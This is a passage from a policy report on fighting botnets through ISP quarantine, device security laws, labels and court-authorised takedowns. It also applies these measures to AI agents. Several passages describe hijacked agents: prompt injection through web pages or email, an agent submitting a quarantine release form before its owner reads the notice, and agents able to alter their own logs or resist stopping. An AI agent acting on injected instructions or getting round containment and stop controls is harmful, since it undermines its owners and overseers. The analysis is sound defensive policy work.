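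These figures come from one ISP and from malware that a restart removes. By 2018, security researchers had found IoT malware that survives a restart. If such malware became common, clean-up rates would presumably fall both with and without quarantine, and we can't tell from the trial which rate would fall further.

### Whether people follow the instructions

The ISP usually can't tell which device is infected, so its instructions have to cover everything from printers to doorbells. Customers are supposed to identify their connected devices, change the passwords on them, restart them, reset the router to its factory settings and choose a new router password.

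In *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (2021), Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues ran a trial with 177 infected customers of a Dutch ISP and its subsidiary to test whether people do this. They interviewed 95 of the customers by telephone two weeks later. Of the 50 interviewees who had received a warning, 46 had taken at least one of the five steps, but only 12 had taken all five. Some had done something else, such as updating the software or unplugging the device. About half of those in quarantine said they had acted simply to get their internet back.

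Among the people interviewed, 90% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 73% of those who had received an email and 51% of those who had heard nothing. This suggests that quarantining 1,000 customers gets about 390 more of them clean than telling them nothing, double the estimate from the earlier trial. Part of the difference between the trials may come from stricter counting, because Rodríguez and colleagues treated any aggressive scanning from a customer's address as a sign of infection, even without Mirai's signature. The earlier trial would have counted a device as clean if other malware had replaced Mirai on it. The comparison is uncertain, though, since only 44% of the control group gave an interview and a new variant was attacking home-automation software at the time.

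The email result is even less certain. A fault in the ISP's mail server left only 16 customers in the email group, all of them at the subsidiary, and just 11 gave interviews. Those 11 reported almost as many steps as the quarantined customers did. Their answers are a reason to test email again with a larger group, but they don't overturn the earlier finding.

In the researchers' statistical model, taking all five steps in the instructions raised the chance of a clean-up by 32%, though the evidence for this was weak. Competing malware reduced the chance by 54%. Receiving a warning mattered more than following its instructions closely, so many customers seem to have found their own solution.

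*The Thing Doesn't Have a Name* (Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) shows why the instructions are hard to follow. The researchers telephoned 17 infected customers, who had received an email but were not in quarantine, and asked them to think aloud while they went through the steps. Only four completed every step. Thirteen identified a device other than the router, mostly by ruling out everything else, but only three of these changed its password. Four thought their device had no password and four didn't know how to change it. One man could not look up his camera because it had no brand name. When they reached the router, nine people unplugged it and plugged it back in instead of doing a factory reset.

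Fourteen of the 17 were nevertheless clean over the next four days, though five customers had Mirai again within another two weeks. The researchers had helped people with the steps they missed, so an ISP that only sends an email should expect worse results. Almost everyone was willing to try, and some moved boxes or accepted having to set up their network again. Stronger pressure would not have helped the man with the nameless camera. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that manufacturers need to make devices confirm when a setting has changed, and that some customers need a person to help them.

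### Quarantining machines that are only vulnerable

Internet providers can also use a walled garden before anything goes wrong. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,688 customers whose devices were not infected but answered certain network queries from anyone. An attacker can send such a device a small request that appears to come from a victim's address, and the device will send the victim a much larger reply. As with Mirai, the device's owner usually suffers no harm.

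The ISP received a list of these devices every day but acted only on Thursdays, using Wednesday's list. It put customers into the walled garden until its 100 places were full, emailed others until the staff had enough cases to handle, and left the rest alone. Luck therefore largely determined which treatment a customer received, which created a natural experiment. By January 2018, 87% of the customers who had only been put in the walled garden no longer had an exposed device, compared with 75% of those who had received only emails and 53% of those who had received no security notice.

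That is a gain of about 340 per 1,000 from quarantine and 220 from email. The real gains may be larger, because nearly 30% of the customers who received no notice appeared in the reports only once. Many of their devices had probably been online only briefly, yet they counted as fixed. Email did much better here than in the Mirai trial, perhaps because closing an opening in the router is easier than finding an infected device.

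Customers resisted this kind of quarantine more, however. About 16% of those notified didn't want to change their settings, because they needed the opening to play games, reach their files or watch a security camera from outside the house. One had paid a technician to set it up. Owners gain nothing from having a device infected, but they may have exposed it on purpose. Similarly, some owners may have deliberately given an AI agent the access that makes it dangerous.

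### What quarantine costs and why few ISPs use it

Much of the cost is support. In the randomised Mirai trial, 52% of quarantined customers contacted the help desk, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email. Van Eeten and Bauer reported a cost of €8 per incoming call. At that rate, 1,000 quarantines would lead to about €4,200 in calls, or €23 for each of the 180 extra clean-ups. That is cheap, but it leaves out emails, the staff who handle releases, and the quarantine system itself. In the larger 2018 study, 27% of customers asked for extra help and 7% asked for a paid technician, a service an ISP could sell.

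About 10% of the 1,208 customers also complained about the disruption, often because they ran a business on a home connection. These businesses included shops, restaurants and a small medical clinic. Card terminals stopped working, and two shop owners said they had to close until the problem was solved. The researchers report no lost emergency calls. But a strict walled garden could cut off an internet telephone or a medical alarm unless the ISP had exempted it, and the ISP may not know that a household has one.

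False alarms seem to be rare, but they are hard on customers. In a few cases the customer paid for a technician who found no infection, then stayed in quarantine while the technician and the ISP resolved the matter. Other customers cleaned the wrong device. One man disconnected his camera, but the infection was in his video recorder, and he was quarantined again. A warning beforehand would make quarantine easier to bear, and 12 of the quarantined customers whom Rodríguez and colleagues interviewed asked for one.

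About 3% of customers in the 2018 study threatened to leave. Çetin and colleagues don't know how many did, but winning a new customer is expensive, so the threat alone may deter ISPs from quarantining customers. An ISP that builds a walled garden pays for it and annoys its customers, while its competitors can avoid both by doing nothing. This is why the researchers who ran the Mirai trial suggest that governments may have to make ISPs liable. A duty on every ISP in a country would also stop customers from escaping quarantine by switching to a less careful one.

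Quarantine fixed 12 more of every 100 exposed devices than email did, but it also costs more. Çetin and colleagues leave open whether the improvement justifies the expense, so a legislator would still have to decide. Emailing customers first and quarantining only those who remain infected would cut off fewer households, but none of these trials tested that sequence systematically.

### Conditions to check before copying it

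All of these studies come from one research group at Delft University of Technology, and probably from the same ISP. Nobody has varied the features of the system one at a time, so it is impossible to say which of them were essential. An ISP or regulator elsewhere can at least check whether the main ones are present:

1. Reports of infections are accurate, and the ISP can match them to customers. A technician should be able to confirm a sample of them.
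2. An ordinary person can remove the infection. Restarting a device was enough for Mirai, but some newer Windows malware in the 2018 study lasted much longer. Watching a few customers try the instructions would reveal most of the problems.
3. Someone in the household will soon open a web browser and see the notice.
4. The customer needs the connection. A household that can easily switch to mobile data has less reason to act.
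5. Leaving is easy the first time or two and harder after repeated failures.
6. Staff are available whenever the ISP cuts people off, and can release a customer quickly in an emergency.
7. Telephones, alarms and other essential services keep working, and the ISP knows which home connections support a business.
8. The ISP keeps checking for several weeks after release and compares the results with those of customers it has not quarantined. Without that comparison, it would take credit for the 74% who clean up anyway.

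A hijacked AI agent on a household PC would meet some of these conditions but not others. If its model runs in a developer's data centre, a strict walled garden would probably stop it, because the program could no longer reach the model. An agent running an open-weight model on the PC itself could continue, and it could use stolen logins on the approved sites, which include webmail and online banking. Restarting the PC might not remove it.

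The release form is another weakness. Rodríguez and colleagues mention that submitting even an empty form restores the connection, and an agent that can control a browser could do this before the owner had read the notice. An ISP could prevent this by requiring a phone call or a code sent to the customer's mobile phone, but that would slow release for everyone. Cloud companies can more simply suspend a customer's account, without relying on anyone in a household to find the right machine.

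## Security rules and labels for device makers

Customers in the quarantine trials were usually willing to act, but they could not add a password setting that the maker had left out. The maker decides how every unit it sells handles logins, whether it installs updates automatically and which services strangers can reach. After Mirai spread through factory passwords, legislators in several countries stopped relying on owners to fix insecure devices and began to regulate makers.

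Owners cannot update devices they don't know they have, even if the law requires it, and even large organisations may not know which devices they own. US federal agencies had until September 2024 to list their networked devices. Two years later, only 15 of 22 agencies had a list and only seven had met all the requirements for it, according to *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

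Governments have used three tools to make devices more secure. A *legal minimum* keeps a device off the market unless it meets certain requirements. A *voluntary label* helps buyers choose more secure devices but leaves insecure ones on sale. *Liability for defects* lets injured people claim compensation from the maker. A label protects a botnet's victims only if enough buyers want a secure device for their own reasons, whereas a legal minimum protects them whatever buyers want.

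### Bans on shared passwords

California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 327, in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. Makers must give connected devices "reasonable" security features suited to what the device does and the information it handles. For a device that people can log in to from outside the home network, a password satisfies the law if it is unique to that unit or the user has to create it before first use. Only public lawyers, such as the state's Attorney General, can enforce the law, so a website's owner cannot sue under it when insecure cameras flood the site with traffic.

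Robert Graham, whose camera Mirai had infected in 98 seconds, criticised the bill shortly before it became law, pointing out that a typical device has several login systems. A maker can put a unique password on the settings page and still leave a shared one on Telnet, which Mirai used to get in. A prosecutor could argue that the shared Telnet password still breaks the law, but nobody seems to have tested this in court. Graham also thought that removing insecure features would do more good than adding secure ones.

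The United Kingdom began with a voluntary code of practice in 2018. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that the share of makers that gave the public a way to report security flaws rose from about 10% that year to about 27% in 2022. After four years of guidance, most makers still lacked one of the cheapest precautions available, which helps to explain why Parliament made three parts of the code compulsory.

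The British rules came into force on 29 April 2024 and cover most consumer devices that connect to the internet. Every password must be unique to the unit or chosen by the user, and a unique password must not follow an obvious pattern, such as counting upwards. The maker must publish a contact for people who find security flaws. It must also state how long it will provide security updates, but the rules set no minimum period. Importers and retailers may not sell a device without the maker's statement of compliance.

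The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which enforces the rules, can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. No such fine seems to have become public. That could mean most makers comply, or that the regulator prefers advice to fines.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further and covers software as well as hardware. From 11 December 2027, makers may sell a product in the EU only if they have assessed its security risks, removed known exploitable flaws and given it secure default settings. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, though users can postpone them or opt out. Makers must provide security fixes for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and consumers get them free.

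The Act also requires products to minimise the harm they do to the availability of other people's services. This directly addresses the externality behind Mirai, because the maker must include the protection in every unit whether or not buyers would pay for it.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe security incident. These reports go to a national computer emergency team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

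National authorities will be able to fine a maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to recall a product. Their inspectors can buy products under a false identity to check them.

| | California | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2020 | April 2024 | Reporting since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 |
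| Passwords | Unique to the unit or set by the user | Unique to the unit or chosen by the user | Secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access |
| Security updates | No specific requirement | The maker must state how long they will last | At least five years for most products |
| Highest fine | SB 327 sets no amount | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

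The December 2027 date still stands, although German industry has asked the Commission to postpone it. The industry submission, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603300060*, objected that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, had left the Act unreformed. The main practical difficulty is a lack of technical standards that tell makers in detail how to comply. In July 2026 the Commission published a draft change that would give the bodies writing these standards two more months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). That would leave makers less time to use the standards before December 2027.

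European makers of wireless devices have security duties before 2027, however. An earlier set of EU rules has required internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks, personal data and payments since August 2025.

### Devices already sold and sellers out of reach

Product rules do little about devices that people already own. The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act will apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duty does cover older products. If a maker learns in 2028 that attackers are exploiting a camera it sold in 2026, it will have to report the flaw and warn users, but the Act won't require it to write a fix.

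Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has a million insecure cameras and owners replace 125,000 of them each year. Four years after a new rule takes effect, half a million old cameras remain. If a fifth of the replacements come from sellers who ignore the rule, 100,000 of the new cameras are also insecure. The number of insecure cameras has fallen by only 40%, even though most makers have complied from the first day. During those four years, warnings and quarantine would still be needed for the cameras that remain insecure.

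Imports are hard to control because customers can buy devices directly from small sellers abroad. EU and British laws put duties on importers and retailers as well as makers, partly so that regulators can pursue someone nearby. But if a household in Lyon orders an unbranded camera from a shop on another continent, the household may be the only party in the EU that has handled it. EU law requires a business in the Union to be responsible for wireless products sold to European buyers, but a seller that ignores the security rules may well ignore that requirement too. Regulators probably have to work through online marketplaces and customs, which each handle goods from many such sellers.

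The United States has also restricted particular brands. Tom's Hardware's *Asus routers gain FCC's 'Conditional Approval' for sale in the US* reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave Asus routers "conditional approval" for sale while TP-Link remained barred. Excluding a large brand is easier than excluding a seller that can soon return to a marketplace under another name.

### Labels in Finland, Singapore, Germany and Japan

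A label lets makers advertise security that shoppers cannot otherwise see. Two cameras may look alike and cost the same even though one will get five years of updates and the other none. If buyers can't tell them apart, the maker that pays for updates has higher costs without attracting more buyers.

| Scheme | Started | Levels | Who checks the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Cybersecurity Label | 2019 | One | The communications authority grants the label after an inspection |
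| Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | 2020 | Four | The maker declares compliance at the two lower levels; laboratories test at the two higher ones |
| Germany's IT Security Label | 2021 | One | The maker declares compliance; the federal cybersecurity office checks the application and can test the product later |
| Japan's JC-STAR | 2025 | Four | The maker declares compliance at the two lower levels; outside assessors check at the two higher ones |

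Singapore's security label for devices has four levels. The lowest requires basics such as no shared default password and a way to install updates. At the highest, a laboratory tries to break into the device. The levels let buyers compare two acceptable products, which they can't do with a single seal. Higher levels cost more to assess, though, and buyers may read more precision into the four levels than the tests can support.

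Since April 2021, Singapore has also required home routers sold there to meet the lowest level of its label. Routers are a sensible product to start with because they connect the other devices in the home. Combining a label with a legal minimum lets a government try out requirements on willing makers before imposing them on everyone.

The German label includes a QR code that links to a page where the cybersecurity office can post current information about the product, such as a serious flaw found after the label was printed. The page helps only buyers who scan the code, and few are likely to scan it again after taking the device home.

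### The American label that no product carries

The FCC set up the US Cyber Trust Mark, a cybersecurity label for Internet of Things products, in March 2024. Its *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) made participation voluntary, as many companies and groups had urged. The commission had reasoned that a label would depend on a "willing, close partnership" between government and industry. Private firms called label administrators will approve products, and a lead administrator will recommend standards and tests.

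The FCC chose UL Solutions, a large product-testing company, as lead administrator in December 2024. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, then investigated UL's ties to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). UL withdrew on 19 December 2025. By then the FCC had conditionally approved 11 label administrators, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 15-Business Day Filing Window* (2026). In April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit that certifies connected devices, to replace UL, and in August it conditionally approved two more administrators.

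None of these firms can yet authorise the label, so no product carries it. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) requires them to obtain accreditation first, within six months of the FCC's standards and testing procedures taking effect. The FCC hasn't settled those standards. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, reports that Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who took charge of the programme in October 2026, wants labels on products in 2027.

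The government had planned to be one of the first big buyers of labelled products. An executive order of June 2025 directed officials to prepare purchasing rules that would require the label on consumer IoT products sold to federal agencies by 4 January 2027. That date is a month away, and no labelled products are available for agencies to buy.

The FCC is taking comments until 23 December 2026 on basic matters, including the Cyber Trust Mark label's design, the public register of products and what happens when a product stops complying (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). It also has to decide how long a certification lasts. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), an industry and stakeholder committee recommended five years to limit the burden on makers, while the FCC's security bureau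 prefers three because threats change quickly. The FCC may require more frequent checks on baby monitors, security cameras and products for children.

Even once the label is available, makers have a reason to hesitate, because the FCC refused to shield participants from lawsuits, according to the Wiley alert. If somebody hacks a labelled camera, its buyers could claim that the label misled them, whereas a maker that promised nothing about security would be harder to accuse. Legal protection would attract more makers, but it would also protect those whose products no longer deserved the label.

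### Whether buyers care and infections fall

People seem to value security once somebody draws their attention to it. In 2019 Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues interviewed 24 American buyers of connected devices. Most had not thought about privacy or security before buying, and those who had looked for information had trouble finding any. But when asked to rank what mattered in a purchase, the buyers put privacy and security close behind features and price. Almost all found a prototype label useful.

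In 2020, Shane Johnson and colleagues asked a large group of British consumers to choose between imaginary products with different features, prices and labels. People chose labelled devices more often and were prepared to pay more for them. But people may overstate what they would pay when no real money is involved, and the survey showed them labels they might not notice in a shop. Emami-Naeini and colleagues later gave 180 participants a financial reason to answer honestly and still found that they would pay more for better security and privacy. These participants were also given the security and privacy information, so the experiment can't show how many shoppers would look for it.

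Nobody seems to have published sales figures showing how much a label changes what people buy. Even strong sales of labelled devices might do little against botnets if their buyers were already careful, because everyone else would keep buying the cheapest products.

No study seems to show that SB 327, the British rules or any of these labels reduced the number of infected devices. An effect would be hard to measure because old devices stay in use for years, attackers switch to new flaws, and a drop in infections may come from an ISP's filtering. Noroozian and colleagues' comparison of ISPs was not designed to test SB 327 and ended in May 2020, only five months after the law took effect. Singapore's router rule would be easier to study because a researcher could compare infection rates for models sold before and after April 2021, allowing for their age.

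There is better evidence about the effect of requiring a different password on every device. In Çetin and colleagues' laboratory test, most devices with factory passwords soon caught Mirai again after a restart. Different passwords would have kept it from getting back in that way. So a password rule would probably stop attacks that guess passwords, but we can't tell from this test how much attackers would gain by switching to other methods.

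### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 attackers had changed their methods, and their botnets had become far more powerful. In May 2025 Aisuru, a botnet made mostly of routers, cameras and video recorders, hit KrebsOnSecurity with 6.3 terabits of traffic per second, about ten times as much as in the 2016 attack that made Mirai famous. Later that year Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, measured an Aisuru attack of 29.7 terabits per second.

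Aisuru relied heavily on flaws in device software, which a unique password does not fix. Researchers at the Chinese security company XLab estimated that it contained about 300,000 devices, roughly as many as Mirai had in September 2016. They reported that in April 2025 its operators broke into a server that the router maker Totolink used to distribute updates, and spread the malware through it. Automatic updates, which Asghari and colleagues recommended after studying Conficker, helped the attackers in this case. Owners still need updates, but the maker has to protect their delivery system, as the Cyber Resilience Act will require.

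Kimwolf, a related botnet, had infected around two million devices by January 2026, many of them cheap TV streaming boxes. Its operators reached devices behind home routers through "residential proxy" services, which sell access to other people's home connections. Many of the boxes had a debugging service switched on that required no password. A general duty to sell devices with secure settings would cover this flaw, but a rule that every password must be unique might not, because the service had no password.

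Another botnet, BadBox 2.0, shows that a password rule does little when the supply chain is compromised. The FBI warned in June 2025 that criminals had infected some devices before anyone bought them and others through apps that owners downloaded during setup. Buyers could therefore have followed every instruction in the manual and still had an infected device. Google, which sued the operators in July, counted more than ten million infected devices, mostly uncertified ones running the open-source version of Android.

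These botnets are evidence that a password ban is not enough. Secure settings, updates and checks on unknown sellers would address much more of what went wrong. The botnets are not a fair test of the EU's rules, because the main duties have not started and many of the devices were in Brazil, India and other countries where those rules don't apply.

### Claims for defective products

If a maker sells an insecure device anyway, liability could in principle make it pay for the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive strengthens this liability for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was at fault. A lack of security updates can count as a defect if supplying them was within the maker's control.

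The directive does much less for a botnet's victims than for the people who own the devices. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss. A person whose hacked heating system floods the house could have a claim, but a shop could not claim for a day's sales lost because 300,000 cameras overwhelmed its website with traffic.

American authorities have sometimes sued makers for misleading customers instead. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission accused D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, of advertising good security while leaving well-known flaws in its products. D-Link agreed in 2019 to run a security programme with outside audits, but paid no fine. Such a case can change one company's behaviour, but it takes years and depends on the company having made a promise about security.

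### Safe defaults for agent software

The Cyber Resilience Act will cover some agent programs without any new law. It applies to software that a company supplies in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge, if the software connects to a device or network. Several of the requirements for devices are easy to turn into settings for a program that runs an AI agent.

| Requirement for products in the EU | What it could mean for an agent program |
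|---|---|
| Secure default settings, with the option of a reset | The agent starts without access to email, payments or other machines, and a reset withdraws whatever the user has granted |
| Protection against unauthorised access | The program takes commands only from a verified account, never from anyone who merely has the right display name |
| Security updates | Fixes install automatically, and the program checks that they come from the maker |
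| Records of important activity | The program logs each action in a place the agent cannot edit |
| Limits on harm to other networks | The program caps how much the agent can spend, how many requests it can send and how many copies it can start |

A verified account would have stopped the stranger in Perez's example who took over an agent by changing his display name. It would not stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads while working for its rightful user. Login checks don't help because the agent opens the page or email itself. Limits on spending and access would reduce the damage, which is a reason to require them even if the maker believes its agent can recognise these attacks.

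Users may also switch the protections off, because some of them make an agent less useful. An agent without access to email can't answer any, whereas a unique password doesn't limit what a camera can do. People who have to approve one request after another may soon stop reading them. A rule could require the agent to ask for approval again before irreversible actions, such as large payments, and allow routine ones without asking, although makers and users will disagree about which actions are routine.

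Free software is harder to regulate because there may be no company behind it. In early 2026 security researchers found that strangers could reach thousands of copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, over the internet. The Cyber Resilience Act places light duties on organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use and exempts them from its fines. Volunteers who publish code outside any business generally fall outside the Act. Giving these volunteers full duties might discourage useful work, much as Moore feared, but if they have none, the person who installs the program has to choose safe settings alone.

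California's law leaves a similar gap because it places no duty on a device's maker for unrelated software that the user adds later. This is fair to laptop makers, who can't know what their customers will install, but it means that a compliant laptop can run a badly configured agent.

### Why labels fit agents poorly

A laboratory can test one camera and learn roughly how other units of the same model will behave until the next update. An agent's behaviour depends on the AI model it uses, the tools its user has connected and the task it receives. A program that supports five models and 20 optional tools has more than five million possible configurations before anybody gives it a task. A laboratory could test only a handful of them, and a harmless result with a calendar tool would be weak evidence of how the same agent would behave with access to a bank account.

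The developer can also replace the model on its own servers after the test, leaving the user's computer unchanged. The FCC's security bureau considers five years too long between checks on a doorbell, but an agent's model could change within even three months and make the original test irrelevant. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change after sale counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Lawyers could argue about whether each new model or payment tool meets that definition.

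EU makers have to assess the risks of a product's intended and reasonably foreseeable uses. A baby monitor has few such uses, but this assessment is difficult for a general agent because its purpose is to do whatever its user asks. The Cyber Trust Mark's rules cover only devices with a radio connection and either a sensor or a part that acts on the physical world. They also leave out other companies' components that the maker doesn't control. If the FCC extended the label to agents on the same terms, it would exclude many of the models and tools that determine what an agent does.

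A label could still cover the parts of an agent program that stay the same whichever model it uses. A tester can check whether strangers can send it commands, whether the agent can alter its own log, whether the stop button works while the agent is busy, and how long the maker promises to provide updates. The label's issuer could list the tested versions in an online register like Germany's and withdraw the label when someone finds a flaw. A buyer would know how well the program keeps intruders out and how easy the agent is to stop, but would still have to judge whether to trust it with a particular job.

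## Emergency removal and shutdown by public order

Rules for new products leave millions of old devices in use, and some owners ignore every warning. When a botnet on such machines has seemed dangerous enough, police have occasionally accessed the machines remotely and disabled the malware, with a judge's permission but usually without the owners' consent. No government seems to have done this to an AI agent yet, but legislators in Washington and London have proposed letting the government order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre.

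### Coreflood, 2011

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed on Windows PCs so that its controllers could steal their banking passwords. By April 2011 it had been around for nearly a decade, and the US government estimated that it had infected more than two million computers. That month, federal prosecutors in Connecticut sued 13 unnamed people under statutes that let a court halt continuing fraud and wiretapping. They also obtained warrants to seize five control servers and 29 domain names.

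The case was unusual because a temporary restraining order let the government respond to the infected PCs. A non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium, ran a substitute server that sent a command to stop Coreflood whenever a PC in the United States contacted it for instructions. The command didn't delete the program, which started again whenever the PC restarted, so the server had to send the command again each time. But while stopped, Coreflood could not steal passwords or update itself, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up. Requests from American PCs fell from nearly 800,000 on 13 April to under 100,000 nine days later. The fall overstates the clean-up, because a PC on which Coreflood had been stopped sent no more requests until it restarted.

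The FBI gave ISPs the addresses of infected PCs so that the ISPs could tell their customers. Owners who wanted to keep Coreflood running could opt out. To delete the program, the FBI asked owners for written permission, on a form warning that the uninstall command might damage the computer. About two dozen victims agreed, with about 19,000 infected machines between them. Those machines were a small part of the botnet, which suggests that an authority can remove little if it has to ask every owner first.

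Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected even to the milder exit command. He argued that nobody could be certain what it would do on strangers' computers, some of which might be doing something important.

### Removal without asking first

Most later operations have gone ahead without owners' consent. They rely on a 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which had generally limited a judge's warrants to one district. One magistrate judge can now authorise a remote search of computers that hackers have damaged, if those computers are in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant, but can do so after the search.

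In December 2023 the FBI used such warrants against the KV botnet, in an operation it made public on 31 January 2024. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had used the botnet to disguise their break-ins at American infrastructure companies. Most of the infected machines were old Cisco and Netgear routers that no longer received security updates, so their owners could not have patched them. Another operation, in January 2024, targeted routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over from ordinary criminals. The criminals had got in through a default administrator password and installed malware called Moobot.

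The PlugX operation relied on a self-delete command that the attackers had built into the malware. PlugX gave its controllers access to Windows PCs, and one version spread on USB drives. The French security company Sekoia took over an abandoned control server in September 2023 and found that it could send the command. French authorities used the command in July 2024. The FBI obtained the first of nine American warrants the following month, and the last expired on 3 January 2025.

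| Operation | Machines in the United States | What the authorities did | How the problem can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Hundreds of thousands told to stop the program; about 19,000 told to delete it | Stopped the program, and deleted it where the owner agreed | The PC restarts and cannot reach the substitute server |
| KV botnet, December 2023 | Hundreds of routers | Deleted the malware and blocked its control traffic | A restart removes the block |
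| Moobot, January 2024 | Hundreds of routers | Deleted malicious files and blocked remote management | A factory reset restores the default password |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Told the malware to delete itself | Someone plugs in an infected USB drive |

None of these measures fixed the weakness permanently. Restarting a camera removes Mirai, but restarting a router in the KV botnet removed the FBI's protection. A factory reset, which the Dutch ISP's instructions recommended, would leave a Moobot router as vulnerable as before unless the owner then changed the password. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding its network on similar old routers. Removal can interrupt an attack quickly, but someone still has to replace the router.

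The FBI said it had tested its commands beforehand and that they did not affect the machines' normal functions or collect the contents of anyone's files. No owner seems to have challenged one of these operations in court, but this is only weakly reassuring because many owners probably never knew about them. The FBI generally sent its notices afterward through ISPs, a route that is unreliable for any warning.

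Senator Ron Wyden opposed the change to Rule 41 because it would let one judge approve the hacking of a vast number of victims' computers, possibly damaging them. The judge also hears only the government's side. Critics have questioned whether a power to search and seize covers changing the settings on somebody's router. These are good reasons for narrow warrants and independent checks afterwards. They are weaker reasons to do nothing, since the hackers who installed the malware already have full control of the machine and the government's operation usually removes only the malware.

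### A coalition that could compel nobody

The Conficker Working Group shows how far an emergency response can get without legal powers. In February 2009, Microsoft, security companies and organisations that run the domain name system began working together to keep the Conficker worm's authors from sending it instructions. This was fairly manageable while the worm tried 250 domain names a day, but a new version was due to generate 50,000 a day from 1 April, spread over more than a hundred countries' domains. The group had to persuade each country's registry to block or reserve the names because it had no power to order it.

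Most cooperated, and the group largely kept the authors away from the botnet, although some infected PCs received an update directly from other infected PCs that April. In its own review, the group called this its biggest success and its inability to clean the infected PCs its biggest failure. Millions of PCs remained infected, and the number then fell at the slow rates Asghari and colleagues measured.

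A court order alone would not have solved this. Whoever controlled Coreflood's server could shut the program down with an exit command, and PlugX had a command that made it delete itself. But Conficker accepted only updates digitally signed by its creators, so the group could log every infected PC that contacted it but could not send any of them a working command. The group would have had to break into the PCs through a security flaw, which is riskier and far harder to justify to their owners.

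The same technical limit would apply to hijacked AI agents. Police can easily stop an agent that obeys strangers, but the next intruder can take it over just as easily. If its maker has fixed that weakness, officials need the owner's login or a flaw in the software. Testing is also harder, because the FBI could try its commands on the same model of router, whereas two copies of an agent program may use different AI models, hold different permissions and be in the middle of different tasks. Deleting an agent could leave a payment incomplete or destroy the record of what the agent had done. If the agent's model runs in a data centre, cutting off the model or suspending the account looks more practical than accessing the owner's PC remotely.

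### How often anybody stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to find out who stops AI systems now. He began with about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Two language models from different laboratories classified the cases independently under rules he set in advance. For each case, the models judged whether anything stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nobody did, whether anyone could have. He kept 1,213 incidents for the analysis.

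In 972 of the cases, or 80%, there was no stop. A stop had been possible in 632 of those, and the models classified the missing element as legal authority in 506 and technical means in 126. Deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores made up much of the group lacking legal authority. In such cases somebody could have intervened in practice, but nobody had clear authority to do so. A law that assigned this authority might therefore achieve a good deal without new technology.

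For systems that act on their own, the pattern reverses, with legal authority missing in five cases and technical means in 30. Requiring companies to build stops into AI agents may well be sensible, but these cases are weak evidence for it. Only six of the 30 involved software agents, far too few to show what usually prevents someone from stopping one. The rest presumably involved mostly vehicles and robots, which act on their own in a different sense.

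The larger figures also need some caution. If somebody stops a system before it does noticeable harm, the case may never reach the database, so the true share of failures without a stop is probably lower than 80%. Deciding whether a stop was possible means judging something that did not happen, often from a brief account. Using two models helps catch errors that only one of them makes, but models trained on similar material can make the same mistake. Whether anyone had legal authority depends on the law where the incident took place, which a short report may not make clear.

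Perez also found that stops were more common for more autonomous systems, and he treats this as an early sign of the problem with agents. A simpler explanation may be that bystanders can see a car driving the wrong way but not a biased score.

### What the law already requires

Perez then surveyed 40 laws, policies and other documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system, and none fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep or when the system may start again. None covers the servers, processors or power supply. So far, the law has focused mainly on those who make or use AI systems and has overlooked the parties that control the hardware.

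The EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and for the organisation using such a system to suspend it when there is reason to think it presents a risk. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence they need and on what conditions the system may resume.

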